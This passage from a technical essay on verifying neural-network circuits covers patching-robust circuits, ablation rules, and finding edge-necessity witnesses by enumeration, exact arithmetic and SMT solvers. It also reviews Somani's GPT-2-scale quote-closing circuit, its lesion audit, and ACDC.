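$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(Z):\quad \lVert f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta.$$

$f_G$ is the full model and $f_C$ is the circuit. $\bar C$ is everything outside the circuit, $Z$ is the region of inputs, and $\mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(Z)$ is the set of joint values that the outside components take as the input ranges over $Z$. Each set of replacement values comes from a single input, so the values are consistent with one another, although they may be inconsistent with the values inside the circuit.

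The experiments used four small vision networks, with single neurons or convolutional filters as the components. For each tested image, $Z$ contained every image that differed from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search with three rules: zero patching, mean patching, and a rule that removed a component only if a verification program certified that the remaining circuit was patching-robust. They then tested all the circuits for patching-robustness.

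| Dataset | Found with zero patching, passed | Found with mean patching, passed | Certified circuits, passed | Cases excluded because the check timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 31% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 12% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 2% |

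The 100% pass rate was guaranteed because the search and the test used the same criterion, so the other methods' pass rates are more informative. Between 38.0 and 58.0% of the circuits found with zero patching passed, and between 33.3 and 63.3% of those found with mean patching. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, so robustness didn't require many more components. But finding one took about 12 minutes on MNIST and 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the other methods.

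The pass rates depend heavily on the size of the region. On MNIST, 87% of the zero-patching circuits and 93% of the mean-patching circuits passed when pixels could change by 0.005, but only 1.2% of each passed at 0.05. If the region shrinks to the tested image alone, the components outside the circuit keep their true values and every circuit passes, even an empty one. This is the leakage problem again, since replacements from a near-copy of the image still carry most of the information about it. The test is good at exposing circuits that depend on one exact replacement value, but it removes much less information than zero or mean ablation. The number of components a circuit appears to need also depends on how much the replacements can vary. The certified MNIST circuits grew from about 11 of the 31 neurons in the smallest region to 23 in the largest.

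### Whether one rule is correct

Li and Janson make the best case for a single correct rule. If two replacements both tell the network nothing about the input and one does less damage, missing information can't explain the difference. They also compared published hand-made circuits with the best ones their search found. Under optimal ablation, the hand-made indirect-object circuit was not far from the best circuit of its size, which had 29% lower loss. Under the other rules, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-made one. Li and Janson infer that the other rules unfairly penalise good circuits, but this assumes that the hand-made circuits contain roughly the right parts.

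Miller and colleagues treat the deletion rule as part of the task's definition. On the Mary-and-John sentences, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation over the task's prompts is appropriate if the circuit only has to select the name. They accept both choices but regard some others as errors, such as testing a circuit specified as edges by ablating nodes. Somani also lists the ablation rule as part of each claim and limits the necessity results to zero ablation.

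For edge necessity, this second view seems right. Optimal ablation gives a unique minimum loss only after a loss function and an input distribution are chosen, and the choice of loss function alone determines whether edge $a$ counts as necessary. Somani's definition also concerns changes to single decisions, while optimal ablation minimises an average loss over inputs.

The verdicts are not arbitrary, however, because some edges are necessary whatever constant replaces them. Writing $C_E^{e = v}$ for the circuit with edge $e$ fixed at $v$, the condition is

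$$\forall v,\ \exists x \in D:\quad d_T(C_E, x) \neq d_T(C_E^{e = v}, x).$$

Edge $c$ meets this condition. The other two edges carry the same values on (1,0) and (1,1), so with $c$ fixed at any constant the circuit gives both inputs the same answer, and one of the two answers must change. Edge $a$ does not meet the condition because zero works as a replacement. An edge that meets the condition is necessary under zero, mean and optimal ablation. It also has a witness pair for every possible source, since the source's value is one of the constants.

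In a large network, an edge carries a vector of hundreds of numbers, so trying every constant is impossible, but the circuit's structure sometimes shows whether the verdict depends on the constant. For instance, the earlier argument about cutting a link in a single chain works for any constant, not only zero, provided that the intact circuit gives both answers somewhere in the domain. Somani's three-edge quote circuit is a single chain, so its verdicts would probably stay the same under another deletion rule, although Somani tested only zero ablation. In a circuit with several routes to the output, an edge can behave like $a$, and a verdict reached with one rule may not hold under another.

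## Finding a witness by enumeration, exact arithmetic or a solver

The most direct way to look for witnesses is to run the circuit with and without each edge on every input in the domain. Somani also uses two methods that avoid the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. One calculates the logits for each prompt as exact fractions, and the other uses an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist.

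### Enumeration

Enumeration needs a finite list of inputs, with the candidate tokens, the deletion rule and the tie rule already fixed. In pseudocode:

```
for e in E:
    witnesses[e] = []

for x in D:
    intact = run(E, x)
    for e in E:
        cut = run(E without e, x)
        if decide(intact) != decide(cut):
            add (x, lead(intact), lead(cut)) to witnesses[e]
```

`run` ablates every edge missing from the list it receives and returns the candidates' logits, `decide` picks the winner, and `lead` gives the winner's margin over the runner-up. If an edge's list is still empty when the loop ends, the edge is unnecessary on $D$, because the loop has tried every input.

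The intact circuit and each of the $|E|$ reduced circuits run once per input, for a total of $|D| \cdot (|E| + 1)$ runs. The earlier four-input example takes 16 runs. Somani's two small circuits have 128 inputs each, so the one with three edges takes 512 runs and the one with six takes 896.

Enumeration fails when the domain is too large to list. Somani's small model has a vocabulary of 32 tokens, so there are about a billion possible sequences of six tokens and about a quadrillion of ten. If the inputs vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel does, no list can be complete.

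Rounding can also cause errors, even on a short list. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only eight binary digits of precision. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1 and −256 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding 256 and −256 first gives 1. If a circuit's score were this sum minus 0.5, its answer would depend on the order of addition. Such an error could create a false witness or hide a real one.

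### Folding a prompt into exact fractions

Exact arithmetic removes the rounding. Every floating-point weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can convert the weights to fractions without changing them, then add, multiply and compare them exactly.

The circuit also contains a nonlinear step, the activation function inside the MLP. Somani uses LeakyReLU, which has two linear pieces:

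$$\text{LeakyReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ \alpha z & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Once the sign of $z$ is known, the function just multiplies $z$ by 1 or by $\alpha$. Somani's folding procedure uses this fact to reduce the circuit to plain arithmetic, one prompt at a time:

1. Fix the prompt, so that the embeddings become known numbers.
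2. Calculate the input to each LeakyReLU unit as a fraction, and use its sign to choose the piece. If the input is exactly zero, both pieces give zero, so either will do.
3. Carry the values through to the candidates' logits and compare them.
4. Delete one edge and recalculate everything that depends on it, including the signs, which the deletion may have changed. If the decision differs from the intact circuit's, record the prompt as a witness. Then do the same for the next edge.

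The four-input example uses ReLU, which works the same way with $\alpha = 0$. On (1,1) the ReLU unit receives 1 and outputs 1, so edge $c$ carries −4. On (0,0) the unit receives −1 and outputs zero. On (1,0) it receives exactly zero, where both pieces give zero.

The procedure gives the same list of witnesses that enumeration would, but with exact logits. Somani folded 1,280 prompts and checked all four target properties, including edge necessity, in 66.61 seconds. About 16 seconds of that was a one-time calculation, and each prompt took about 0.04 seconds.

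Folding only works if every operation turns fractions into fractions. Exponentials and square roots generally don't, and a standard transformer uses both. The method also handles one prompt at a time, so it has trouble with large domains, as enumeration does.

### Asking a solver

Each edge is checked with a separate solver query, which treats the input as an unknown in $D$. The query describes the intact circuit and the reduced circuit with two sets of equations that share this input, and it requires the two decisions to differ. The solver then looks for an input that satisfies all these constraints.

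For edge $a$ of the example, with $s$ as the intact score and $s'$ as the score when $a$ carries zero, the query is

$$x_1, x_2 \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad r = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

$$s = 4x_1 - 4r - 0.5, \qquad s' = 2x_1 - 4r - 0.5, \qquad (s > 0) \neq (s' > 0).$$

A solver can split the maximum into its two cases. If $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is negative, both inputs are 0 and both scores are −0.5. Otherwise $r = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so $s = 3.5 - 4x_2$ and $s' = 3.5 - 2x_1 - 4x_2$. If $x_2$ is 1, neither score is positive. If $x_2$ is 0, then $x_1$ must be 1, and the scores are 3.5 and 1.5, both positive. The decisions never differ, so the query is unsatisfiable and $a$ has no witness. For edge $c$, the reduced score is $4x_1 - 0.5$, and the solver would return the witness (1,1).

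A result of "satisfiable" comes with a witness, which anyone can check by running both circuits on it. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input in $D$ is a witness, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the solver and the equations. A solver can also return "unknown", usually because it has run out of time or can't handle one of the operations. This leaves open whether a witness exists, however long the solver ran.

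The restriction to $D$ is easy to overlook. Without it, the solver could return $x = (0.2, 0)$ for edge $a$, where the scores are 0.3 and −0.1, but this point is outside $D$. In a language model, the equivalent mistake would be to return a vector that is not any token's embedding.

Splitting into cases also makes these queries slow. Each ReLU unit has two cases, so 100 units have up to $2^{100}$ combinations. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) consider the general problem of deciding whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within other given limits. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. It remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

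Their proof also explains why folding is so fast. Once each unit's linear piece is known, the rest of the problem is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The hard part is choosing the pieces, but fixing the prompt determines all of them, so no search is needed.

### What makes a transformer hard to encode

ReLU units are among the easier parts of a network to encode for a solver. Somani identifies four harder parts of a standard transformer and tries replacements for each.

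| Part of the transformer | Why it is hard to encode | Somani's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights | It uses exponentials | Sparsemax |
| LayerNorm, which rescales the vectors between components | It divides by a standard deviation, which involves a square root | Signed L1 BandNorm, or no normalization at all |
| GELU, the MLP's activation function | It is a smooth curve with no linear pieces | LeakyReLU |
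| Attention products | They multiply one unknown by another | An explicit rule for where the head attends |

Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and are closest to the scores. For scores of 1 and 0.6, it gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If two scores differ by 1 or more, the higher one gets all the weight. BandNorm subtracts the mean from a vector, separates the positive entries from the negative ones, and keeps the total size of each group within a fixed band. Both need only arithmetic and comparisons, although the comparisons create more cases for the solver to handle.

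These replacements still leave the products in attention. A head multiplies a query vector by a key vector to get each score, then multiplies the resulting weights by the value vectors. Both steps multiply quantities that depend on the unknown input, so linear arithmetic can't express the problem. Somani therefore calls the redesigned model SMT-representable, meaning that one can write down its equations exactly but a solver may not be able to solve them. In later circuits, Somani replaces the query–key calculation with a short symbolic program that selects positions by their tokens or their place in the sequence. The selection is then fixed for a given prompt, and the output is a linear function of the values.

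The substitutions also make a model's predictions worse. Somani trained models of GPT-2's size from scratch and compared their cross-entropy loss (average prediction error) on held-out web text. The baseline's loss was 3.134. Sparsemax alone increased it by 0.063, BandNorm alone by 0.184, and both together with LeakyReLU by 0.196. BandNorm therefore accounts for most of the increase. Somani also cites earlier work that fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a much larger model, to run without any LayerNorm, which raised its loss by about 0.03. The later GPT-2-scale experiments take the same approach.

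BandNorm also led to "unknown" results for robustness, one of Somani's properties, which requires that small changes to the circuit's final vector leave its decision the same. In a retrained small model, half the inputs in each domain lay close to a boundary between two of BandNorm's branches. Searches found no change that altered a decision, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness across the boundary. A matching model without normalization has no such boundaries, and its decisions passed the robustness check.

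### What the encodings cost

An encoding's size can be measured by its number of assertions, the separate constraints that the solver receives. Somani counts about 113,000 assertions per edge in one small quote-closing circuit and about 66,000 in another with the same five edges. The second count is lower apparently because that circuit omits BandNorm, which adds about 50 assertions each time it is used. A third variant, with symbolic programs in place of the query–key products, needs about 31,000 per edge. This figure is harder to compare with the others because Somani had to extract the circuit again after installing the programs, and the layout changed.

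The size of the encoding matters even more in a model as large as GPT-2. A monolithic encoding, which keeps every intermediate value as a separate unknown, took about 494 seconds for a single input. At that rate, 1,280 inputs would take more than seven days, whereas folding takes just over a minute. The monolithic encoding is slower because it includes values that the prompt already determines.

The slower method is still useful for checking the faster one. Somani ran the slower method on eight prompts and compared the results with the folded ones. A mistake in the folding code would probably have made the results disagree, but eight prompts can't rule out an error that affects only a few other prompts.

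### Whether a small domain needs a solver

With 128 inputs, enumeration is enough to decide whether a circuit matches a reference program, as Somani acknowledges. Somani's reasons for using the solver include that it can find witnesses for necessary edges and that it can handle continuous changes. The first reason is weak for these domains, because the loop at the start of this section finds every witness in under a thousand runs. In the folded test at GPT-2 scale, the final comparisons took no measurable solver time.

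The second reason is better. Robustness is a claim about infinitely many possible changes to the circuit's final vector, and no loop can try them all. Even here, though, a circuit without normalization doesn't need a search. Suppose the change can add or subtract at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. The gap between two candidates' logits is then a linear function of the vector, with coefficients $u$, and the change can move it by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |u_i|$. If the winning candidate leads by $m$, the decision is safe whenever

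$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i|}.$$

Somani's folding procedure uses a bound of this kind. A solver becomes more useful when nonlinear steps lie between the change and the output, or when a domain is finite but too large to list. Somani's necessity results don't yet include such a large finite domain. For these results, the main benefit of the SMT formulation is that necessity, equivalence and robustness can be written in one format and checked with the same procedure.

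### Searching a continuous region

In some domains, values between the listed inputs are also valid. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example were pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the point (0.2, 0) would be a real witness for edge $a$. The edge would therefore be necessary on the whole unit square, even though it is unnecessary on the four corners.

Hadad and colleagues search such regions with what they call a siamese encoding, which joins the full model and a copy of the candidate circuit into a single network. Both halves receive the same image, and the network outputs both sets of logits. An ordinary verification program can then check whether the two sets stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other for every image in the region. To test replacement values as well, they give the two halves separate inputs and copy activations from the full model into the parts of the other half outside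 the circuit.

The proofs revealed many failures that a few test images had missed. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits chosen by checking three images at a time. Only 19.2% of the circuits chosen by checking images stayed within the tolerance when each pixel could vary by 0.01. 73.0% of them passed a criterion closer to a decision test, which required the winning digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up.

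The same encoding would work for a single edge if the two halves were $C_E$ and $C_{E \setminus \{e\}}$ and the query required their decisions to differ. Hadad and colleagues instead compare the reduced circuit with the full model, because their search removes a component only if the verifier certifies that the smaller circuit is still faithful.

A failed certification is not a witness, because the verifier may have run out of time. Hadad and colleagues limit most queries to 45 seconds and report the unfinished ones as unknown. Under the removal rule, a timeout would presumably leave the component in place, so some components may remain only because a proof took too long. On MNIST under the decision-like criterion, certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons and the others 5.2. Some of the extra neurons probably make the circuit more robust, but the difference in size alone doesn't show that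 each one is necessary.

Verifiers also save time by calculating bounds on the outputs instead of exact ranges. Suppose the tolerance is 2.0 and the true difference between the outputs never exceeds 1.8. If the verifier calculates a loose bound of 2.3, it can't certify the removal, even though no image violates the tolerance.

Even a genuine violation may not meet Somani's definition, because it could be an image on which one logit moves by more than $\delta$ while the decision stays the same. If the faithfulness test requires identical decisions and the intact circuit passes it throughout the region, then a violation is a witness for the removed component, as with local minimality earlier, at least in the circuit as it stood at that point in the search.

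### Witnesses and counterexamples

Solvers can also test an explanation of what a circuit does, if the explanation is written as a short program. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input on which the program and the circuit give different outputs. Like a witness, a counterexample is an input returned with a "satisfiable" result, but it shows that the explanation is wrong, not that an edge is necessary.

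| Solver's answer | Circuit with the edge against circuit without it | Circuit against a proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | The input is a witness, so the edge is necessary | The input is a counterexample, so the explanation is wrong |
| Unsatisfiable | The edge is unnecessary on $D$ | The explanation is right on $D$ |
| Unknown | No verdict | No verdict |

Somani's example is a circuit that tracks quotation marks. Its attention was too hard to encode, so Somani trained a surrogate, a small ReLU network that copied the circuit's decisions on a limited domain. The candidate explanations came from a restricted family of programs built from parts such as counters, toggles and simple state machines. One program agreed with the circuit on all the examples used to select it. The solver then found a three-token input on which they differed: an exclamation mark, a double quotation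 mark and another exclamation mark. The program answered with a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate answered with a single one.

The program's answer, "double", is the error even though the only quotation mark in the input is double, because the program was supposed to describe the circuit and the circuit answers differently. This input rules out every program that answers "double" on it. Somani found that no program in the family matches the circuit throughout the domain, although one outside the family might. In a second task, counting brackets, the solver proved a short program equivalent to the surrogate.

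None of this shows whether any edge is necessary, because no part of the circuit was removed. A surrogate couldn't easily show this either. It reproduces the circuit's decisions but has no parts that correspond to the circuit's edges, so testing the deletion of an edge would require fitting another surrogate to the circuit without that edge.

### Checking a proof against the running model

Folding and solver queries prove facts about an exact version of the circuit, but the model people use runs in floating point. Somani limits the proofs to the exact version and runs the small circuits in PyTorch on every input to catch mismatches. This check enumerates the whole domain, but checking a single witness only requires running the two circuits on that one input.

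Two mathematically equivalent versions of a model can produce different numbers. After removing LayerNorm from a GPT-2-sized model, Somani merged the remaining fixed scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. This changed the order of the calculations, and in BF16 some values appeared to shift by large amounts. Somani therefore merged the factors in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the two versions in 32-bit. The exact export went ahead only if the numerical differences, top predictions and overall loss all passed preset limits.

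Floating-point and exact logits can agree closely and still give different decisions on some prompts, because rounding can erase a very small margin. If each floating-point logit is within $\eta$ of its exact value, the gap between two candidates can be off by at most $2\eta$, so any decision with a recorded margin above $2\eta$ is the same in both versions. This guarantee covers a witness only if the margin exceeds $2\eta$ both with the edge and without it. That condition can fail in a single-chain circuit, where cutting an edge often leaves the candidates exactly tied. Rounding may then break the tie either way, so the floating-point model may not have the same witnesses as the exact one.

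## The quote-closing circuit and its 640 witnesses per edge

Somani tests edge necessity at two scales. The smaller model has about 8,000 parameters and learned only to close quotation marks and brackets. The larger one is a modified language model of GPT-2's size. Every edge of its quote-closing circuit has exactly 640 witnesses. This count comes from the make-up of the test prompts and doesn't measure how important each edge is.

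### Two circuits in a very small model

Somani trained one small transformer on both tasks together until it chose the right candidate every time, then extracted a separate circuit for each task. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six.

Somani used the solver to prove four properties of each circuit over its task's 128 token sequences: equivalence with the reference program, edge necessity, robustness and invariance. Invariance means that changing tokens irrelevant to the task doesn't change the decision.

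The reference program's answer depends only on the opening mark, so if a circuit matches the program on every input, its output can't depend on the other tokens either. Equivalence therefore implies invariance, but it doesn't imply necessity, because a matching circuit can still contain an idle edge. All nine edges of the quote-closing circuit passed the necessity test.

The test is easy to pass because one witness per edge is enough. Somani presents these experiments as a proof of concept for the method. A model this small also has far fewer components than one trained on ordinary text, so there are fewer alternative routes that could make an edge unnecessary.

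### A three-edge circuit at GPT-2's size

The first version of Somani's paper, from May 2026, contained no verified circuit at this scale. Somani wrote that the encodings were still too large and called a proof about a GPT-2-scale circuit the most direct next milestone. The July revision reports such a proof for a quote-closing circuit.

This result required changing the model as well as the verifier. Somani removed the model's normalization and replaced attention head 7.11 (layer 7, head 11, counting from 0) with a short symbolic program that chooses which positions to read. In the next step, called constrained calibration, Somani trained only the program's readouts, the weights through which its output enters the rest of the network.

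The resulting circuit is a single chain:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits

The program head moves MLP 0's output from the selected position to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of one of the two closing marks. This fits the simple account of quote closing in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, in which a model stores which mark opened the string and reproduces it at the end.

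Somani tested the chain on 1,280 prompts, 640 in which the string opens with a single quotation mark and 640 in which it opens with a double one. The circuit answers all of them correctly. Deleting any one of its three edges changes the answer on 640 prompts, which are either all the single-quote prompts or all the double-quote ones.

### Why the count is 640

This is probably because the circuit is a single chain. Cutting any link leaves a circuit that gives the same answer for every input, and that answer is right for one class and wrong for the other.

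Write $t_e$ for the token that the circuit always returns once edge $e$ is gone. Because the intact circuit agrees with the reference program $P$ throughout the domain, the witnesses for $e$ are

$$W(e) = \{x \in D : P(x) \neq t_e\}.$$

$W(e)$ contains every single-quote prompt if $t_e$ is the double quotation mark, and every double-quote prompt if $t_e$ is the single mark. Each class has 640 prompts, so $W(e)$ has 640 members in either case.

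With the last edge cut, the fixed answer depends only on any constant terms left at the output, or on the tie rule if there are none. With the first edge cut, MLP 0 still outputs a constant vector, which the program head passes on. The two cuts could therefore leave different fixed answers, so two edges with 640 witnesses each might share all of them or none.

The argument could fail if information about the quotation mark gets through the program's selection of positions, which can depend on the tokens and is not one of the circuit's three edges. With the first edge cut, MLP 0 writes the same vector at every position, so the selection makes no difference as long as its total weight is the same on every prompt. With the second edge cut, the head has nothing to copy from any position. The witness counts suggest that no information about the quotation mark gets through this way.

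An unbalanced domain would have changed the counts. If 1,000 of the prompts had opened with a double mark and 280 with a single one, an edge whose removal made the circuit always output "double" would have 280 witnesses, and one whose removal made it always output "single" would have 1,000. The second edge would look more than three times as important, although removing either edge blocks the same information.

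So the counts can't rank the edges. They also provide less independent evidence than 1,920 changed decisions (three edges times 640) might suggest, because once a single chain gives both answers correctly, a witness for each edge follows from the chain's shape. The more substantial result is that three edges are enough to answer all 1,280 prompts. The necessity test still checks the implementation, because if the code had accidentally left another route open, at least one cut would probably have had fewer witnesses.

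### Head 9.0 and the lesion audit

The test mattered more before the circuit became a chain. Somani's selection had also included head 9.0, the first head in layer 9, and when two heads carry information to the output, the circuit's shape does not guarantee that every edge has a witness. Head 9.0 proved individually redundant, meaning that the circuit could do without it, and Somani dropped it when extracting the circuit again.

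Somani also removed parts of the circuit from the full, otherwise untouched model, without using the calibrated program. The paper calls this a lesion audit. The results differ sharply from those for the isolated circuit.

| What is running | What Somani sets to zero | Correct decisions out of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| The three-edge circuit | Nothing | 1,280 |
| The three-edge circuit | Any one edge | 640 |
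| The untouched full model | Heads 7.11 and 9.0 together | 1,256 |
| The untouched full model | The whole selected circuit | 710 |

Without either head, the full model is still right 98% of the time, so it must have other routes for getting the opening mark's identity to the output. The isolated circuit doesn't have these routes.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Let the score be the double mark's logit minus the single mark's, so a positive score means "double". A constant term adds 0.5 on every prompt. On double-quote prompts, head 7.11 adds 3, head 9.0 adds 1 and the rest of the model adds 6. On single-quote prompts, each of these three subtracts the amount it adds on double-quote prompts.

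| What is running | Score on a double-quote prompt | Score on a single-quote prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10.5 | −9.5 |
| Full model without either head | 6.5 | −5.5 |
| Circuit using both heads | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Circuit using 7.11 only | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Circuit using 9.0 only | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Circuit with neither head | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the full model, removing both heads, 7.11 and 9.0, never changes the answer. In the circuit that uses both, removing either one alone doesn't change it, so neither has a witness. Once 9.0 is gone, 7.11 is the only part left that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and removing it turns every "single" into "double". Head 7.11 does the same thing in each case, and it becomes necessary only because everything that could replace it is gone.

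The real 7.11 may have been necessary even with 9.0 present, depending on how much each head contributed. In both the example and Somani's results, necessity inside the circuit doesn't carry over to the model.

The last row of the audit is harder to interpret. Removing the whole selected circuit leaves 710 correct decisions, only 70 more than a model would get by always giving the same answer. This could mean that the model depends on the whole circuit, but most of the damage could also come from cutting its first edge, which runs from the embedding into MLP 0. Cutting that edge changes what MLP 0 sends to every later component, including the heads that provide the alternative routes. In that case the model depends on the start of the circuit, while 7.11 is one of several components that can complete the computation.

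The gap between 1,256 and 710 also fits this interpretation. If the late part of the circuit were the bottleneck, removing the two heads would already have caused most of the harm.

### What freezing the other parameters guarantees

Somani's calibration trained only the readouts and froze everything else. Training the whole model could have undermined the result. With the original head 7.11 gone, another head might have learned to copy quotation marks, leaving the program little to do, or MLP 0 might have learned a new quote signal suited to the program. Freezing the other weights rules out both. Any alternative route in the calibrated model runs through components whose weights are unchanged, and MLP 0 computes the same thing from a token as it did before calibration.

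Freezing does not remove routes that already existed. The lesion audit shows that the untouched model had at least one good alternative to heads 7.11 and 9.0. Since calibration leaves those weights alone, the alternative is presumably still there and could do the task if the program head failed. Deleting head 7.11 from the calibrated model would therefore probably not stop it from closing strings. This does not affect Somani's necessity result, which concerns only the isolated circuit.

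Freezing also doesn't establish that the original head did what the program head does now, because the readouts are new. If MLP 0's output differs between the two kinds of quotation mark, training can find readouts that turn the difference into the right answer, whether or not the original head made much use of it. Training could probably also have fitted the readouts to the opposite rule, closing double quotes with single ones. That circuit would also be a three-edge chain with 640 witnesses per edge on these prompts. The information is certainly available in MLP 0's output, and one late head is enough to deliver it, but the audit suggests that the original model didn't rely much on that head.

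This worry extends beyond Somani. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a replication of Gao and colleagues' main results on three natural-language tasks and tests of whether the extracted circuits reflect what the models do. In one deliberately nonsensical task, the model had to continue a prompt with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A comparable circuit for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

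In other cases, a component changed its role when the rest of the model was removed. In one pruned circuit, an attention output indicated whether the first name in the prompt was male or female, but in the original model, its value at the end of the prompt didn't depend on the first name. An edge leaving such a component could easily have witnesses in the circuit, but they would be evidence about a role the component has only in that circuit.

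The post also identifies a way that pruned circuits can reach a misleadingly low loss. If a circuit writes only a small amount towards the right answer, the final normalization step scales it up, which inflates the circuit's confidence in that answer. When the scaling factors were held at their values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Somani's GPT-2-scale model has no normalization, so this can't happen there. But because the projected decision ignores margins, even a tiny contribution from one head can decide between the two candidates if nothing else separates them.

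A commenter on the post proposes removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside components instead of all of them at once. In Somani's chain, this would leave some of the alternative routes running each time and show whether head 7.11 matters only when every alternative is removed or also when only a few are. The existing results cover only the cases where all or none of the outside components are removed.

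### The resemblance to a sparse model's circuit

Somani's chain resembles the sparse circuit of Gao and colleagues, which also runs from the first MLP to a single late attention head (head 82 in layer 10). This resemblance is the best reason to think the chain is a natural way for a transformer to close strings.

The similarity is strongest for the copying step. For the step that finds the opening mark, part of the similarity comes from Somani's design. Gao and colleagues' head learned which position to attend to, with a nearly constant query at the end of the string. They checked this by fixing the query at one value across the training data, which barely affected the model's loss. In Somani's circuit, a symbolic program finds the mark. A program that selects the right position shows that such a rule is enough, but it is no evidence that head 7.11 originally found the mark the same way.

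The two circuits also support different claims about their parts. Each of Gao and colleagues' nine edges is a single weight, and the four main components (two neurons, a query–key channel and a value channel) have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. Somani's edges carry whole vectors, so a necessity result can't identify which part of the vector matters. Gao and colleagues also used a different deletion rule, mean ablation. Their model learned only from Python code, and their tokenizer treats an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token, so the token itself already partly identifies the start of a string.

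Gao and colleagues also report that deleting a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact sparse model badly damages the model's performance on the task. In Somani's audit, the nearest equivalent is removing the whole selected circuit, which left 710 correct decisions, but the damage to MLP 0 complicates the comparison. Removing only the two late heads did not cause similar damage. A model trained with very few weights may have fewer spare routes than a dense one, but this is hard to judge from these experiments because they used different models and deletion rules.

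Another experiment gives some reason to expect a similar mechanism in dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with linear maps ("bridges") translating between their activations. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to look as it would for a single quote, and passed the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote. It seems to store the type of quotation mark in a form that corresponds to the sparse model's, but the training explicitly pushed the two models' activations to match. The experiment also didn't identify which heads in the dense model read the signal, and the lesion audit makes that part of Somani's chain doubtful.

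### How well established the result is

The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Somani, while Gao and colleagues presented their work as a poster at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In the preprint's first version, Somani acknowledges using GPT-5.5 Pro to help draft the manuscript and takes responsibility for the experiments and claims. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication or detailed critique of Somani's necessity results.

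Somani has published code and verification records, which are especially useful for this kind of claim because anyone with the calibrated model and the list of prompts could recheck all 1,920 changed decisions in a few thousand runs of the circuit. The arithmetic is the easiest part to confirm, and a count of 640 per edge is unsurprising given the explanation above.

Repeating the extraction and calibration with another random seed, or with the readouts trained on the reversed rule, would be more informative. If the reversed rule produced an equally small and accurate chain, the success of calibration would be weak evidence about how the original model closes strings. If runs with different seeds kept selecting head 7.11, that would at least suggest the choice wasn't an accident of one run. Even then, the findings would apply to a modified GPT-2, without normalization and with a program in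 place of one head.

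## Judging necessity from sampled inputs

Somani's quote-closing circuit has a domain of 1,280 prompts, so a program can try every one. Most behaviours of an ordinary language model have no complete list of prompts to test. For the Mary-and-John task, a single sentence template filled from 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects gives 3,960,000 prompts, and English has many other ways to describe a gift. Researchers therefore sample prompts, delete edges and average the effect, but they can rarely tell from the average whether any single decision changed.

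### ACDC and the accumulation of small changes

The algorithm ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for this kind of test. Each prompt in its sample has a corrupted partner that lacks the behaviour. For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the year in the partner ends in 01, which permits almost any two-digit completion. A deleted edge carries the value it has on the partner. The loop is short:

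```
H = full graph
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge w → v in H:
        H_new = H without w → v
        if KL(full, H_new) - KL(full, H) < τ:
            H = H_new
return H
```

`KL` is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's predictions and the reduced graph's, averaged over the sample. A deletion becomes permanent if it lowers this average or raises it by less than the threshold τ.

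An edge that ACDC keeps may still have no effect in the finished circuit, because ACDC tests it while most of the graph upstream is intact. Suppose ACDC keeps the edge from $w$ to $v$ and later deletes every edge into $w$. Component $w$ then computes its output entirely from the partner's values, so $v$ receives the same value from $w$ whether the edge is kept or cut. The order in which ACDC visits a node's incoming edges can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case.

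Deletions that are each negligible can also add up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies ACDC with a threshold of about 0.00025 to Pythia-410m, whose graph has 80,581 edges. ACDC removed roughly 77,000 edges, and the remaining circuit's divergence from the model was 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold, because the threshold limits each step rather than the total. The threshold also strongly affects which edges survive. In that study, moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three.

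### How an average hides a witness

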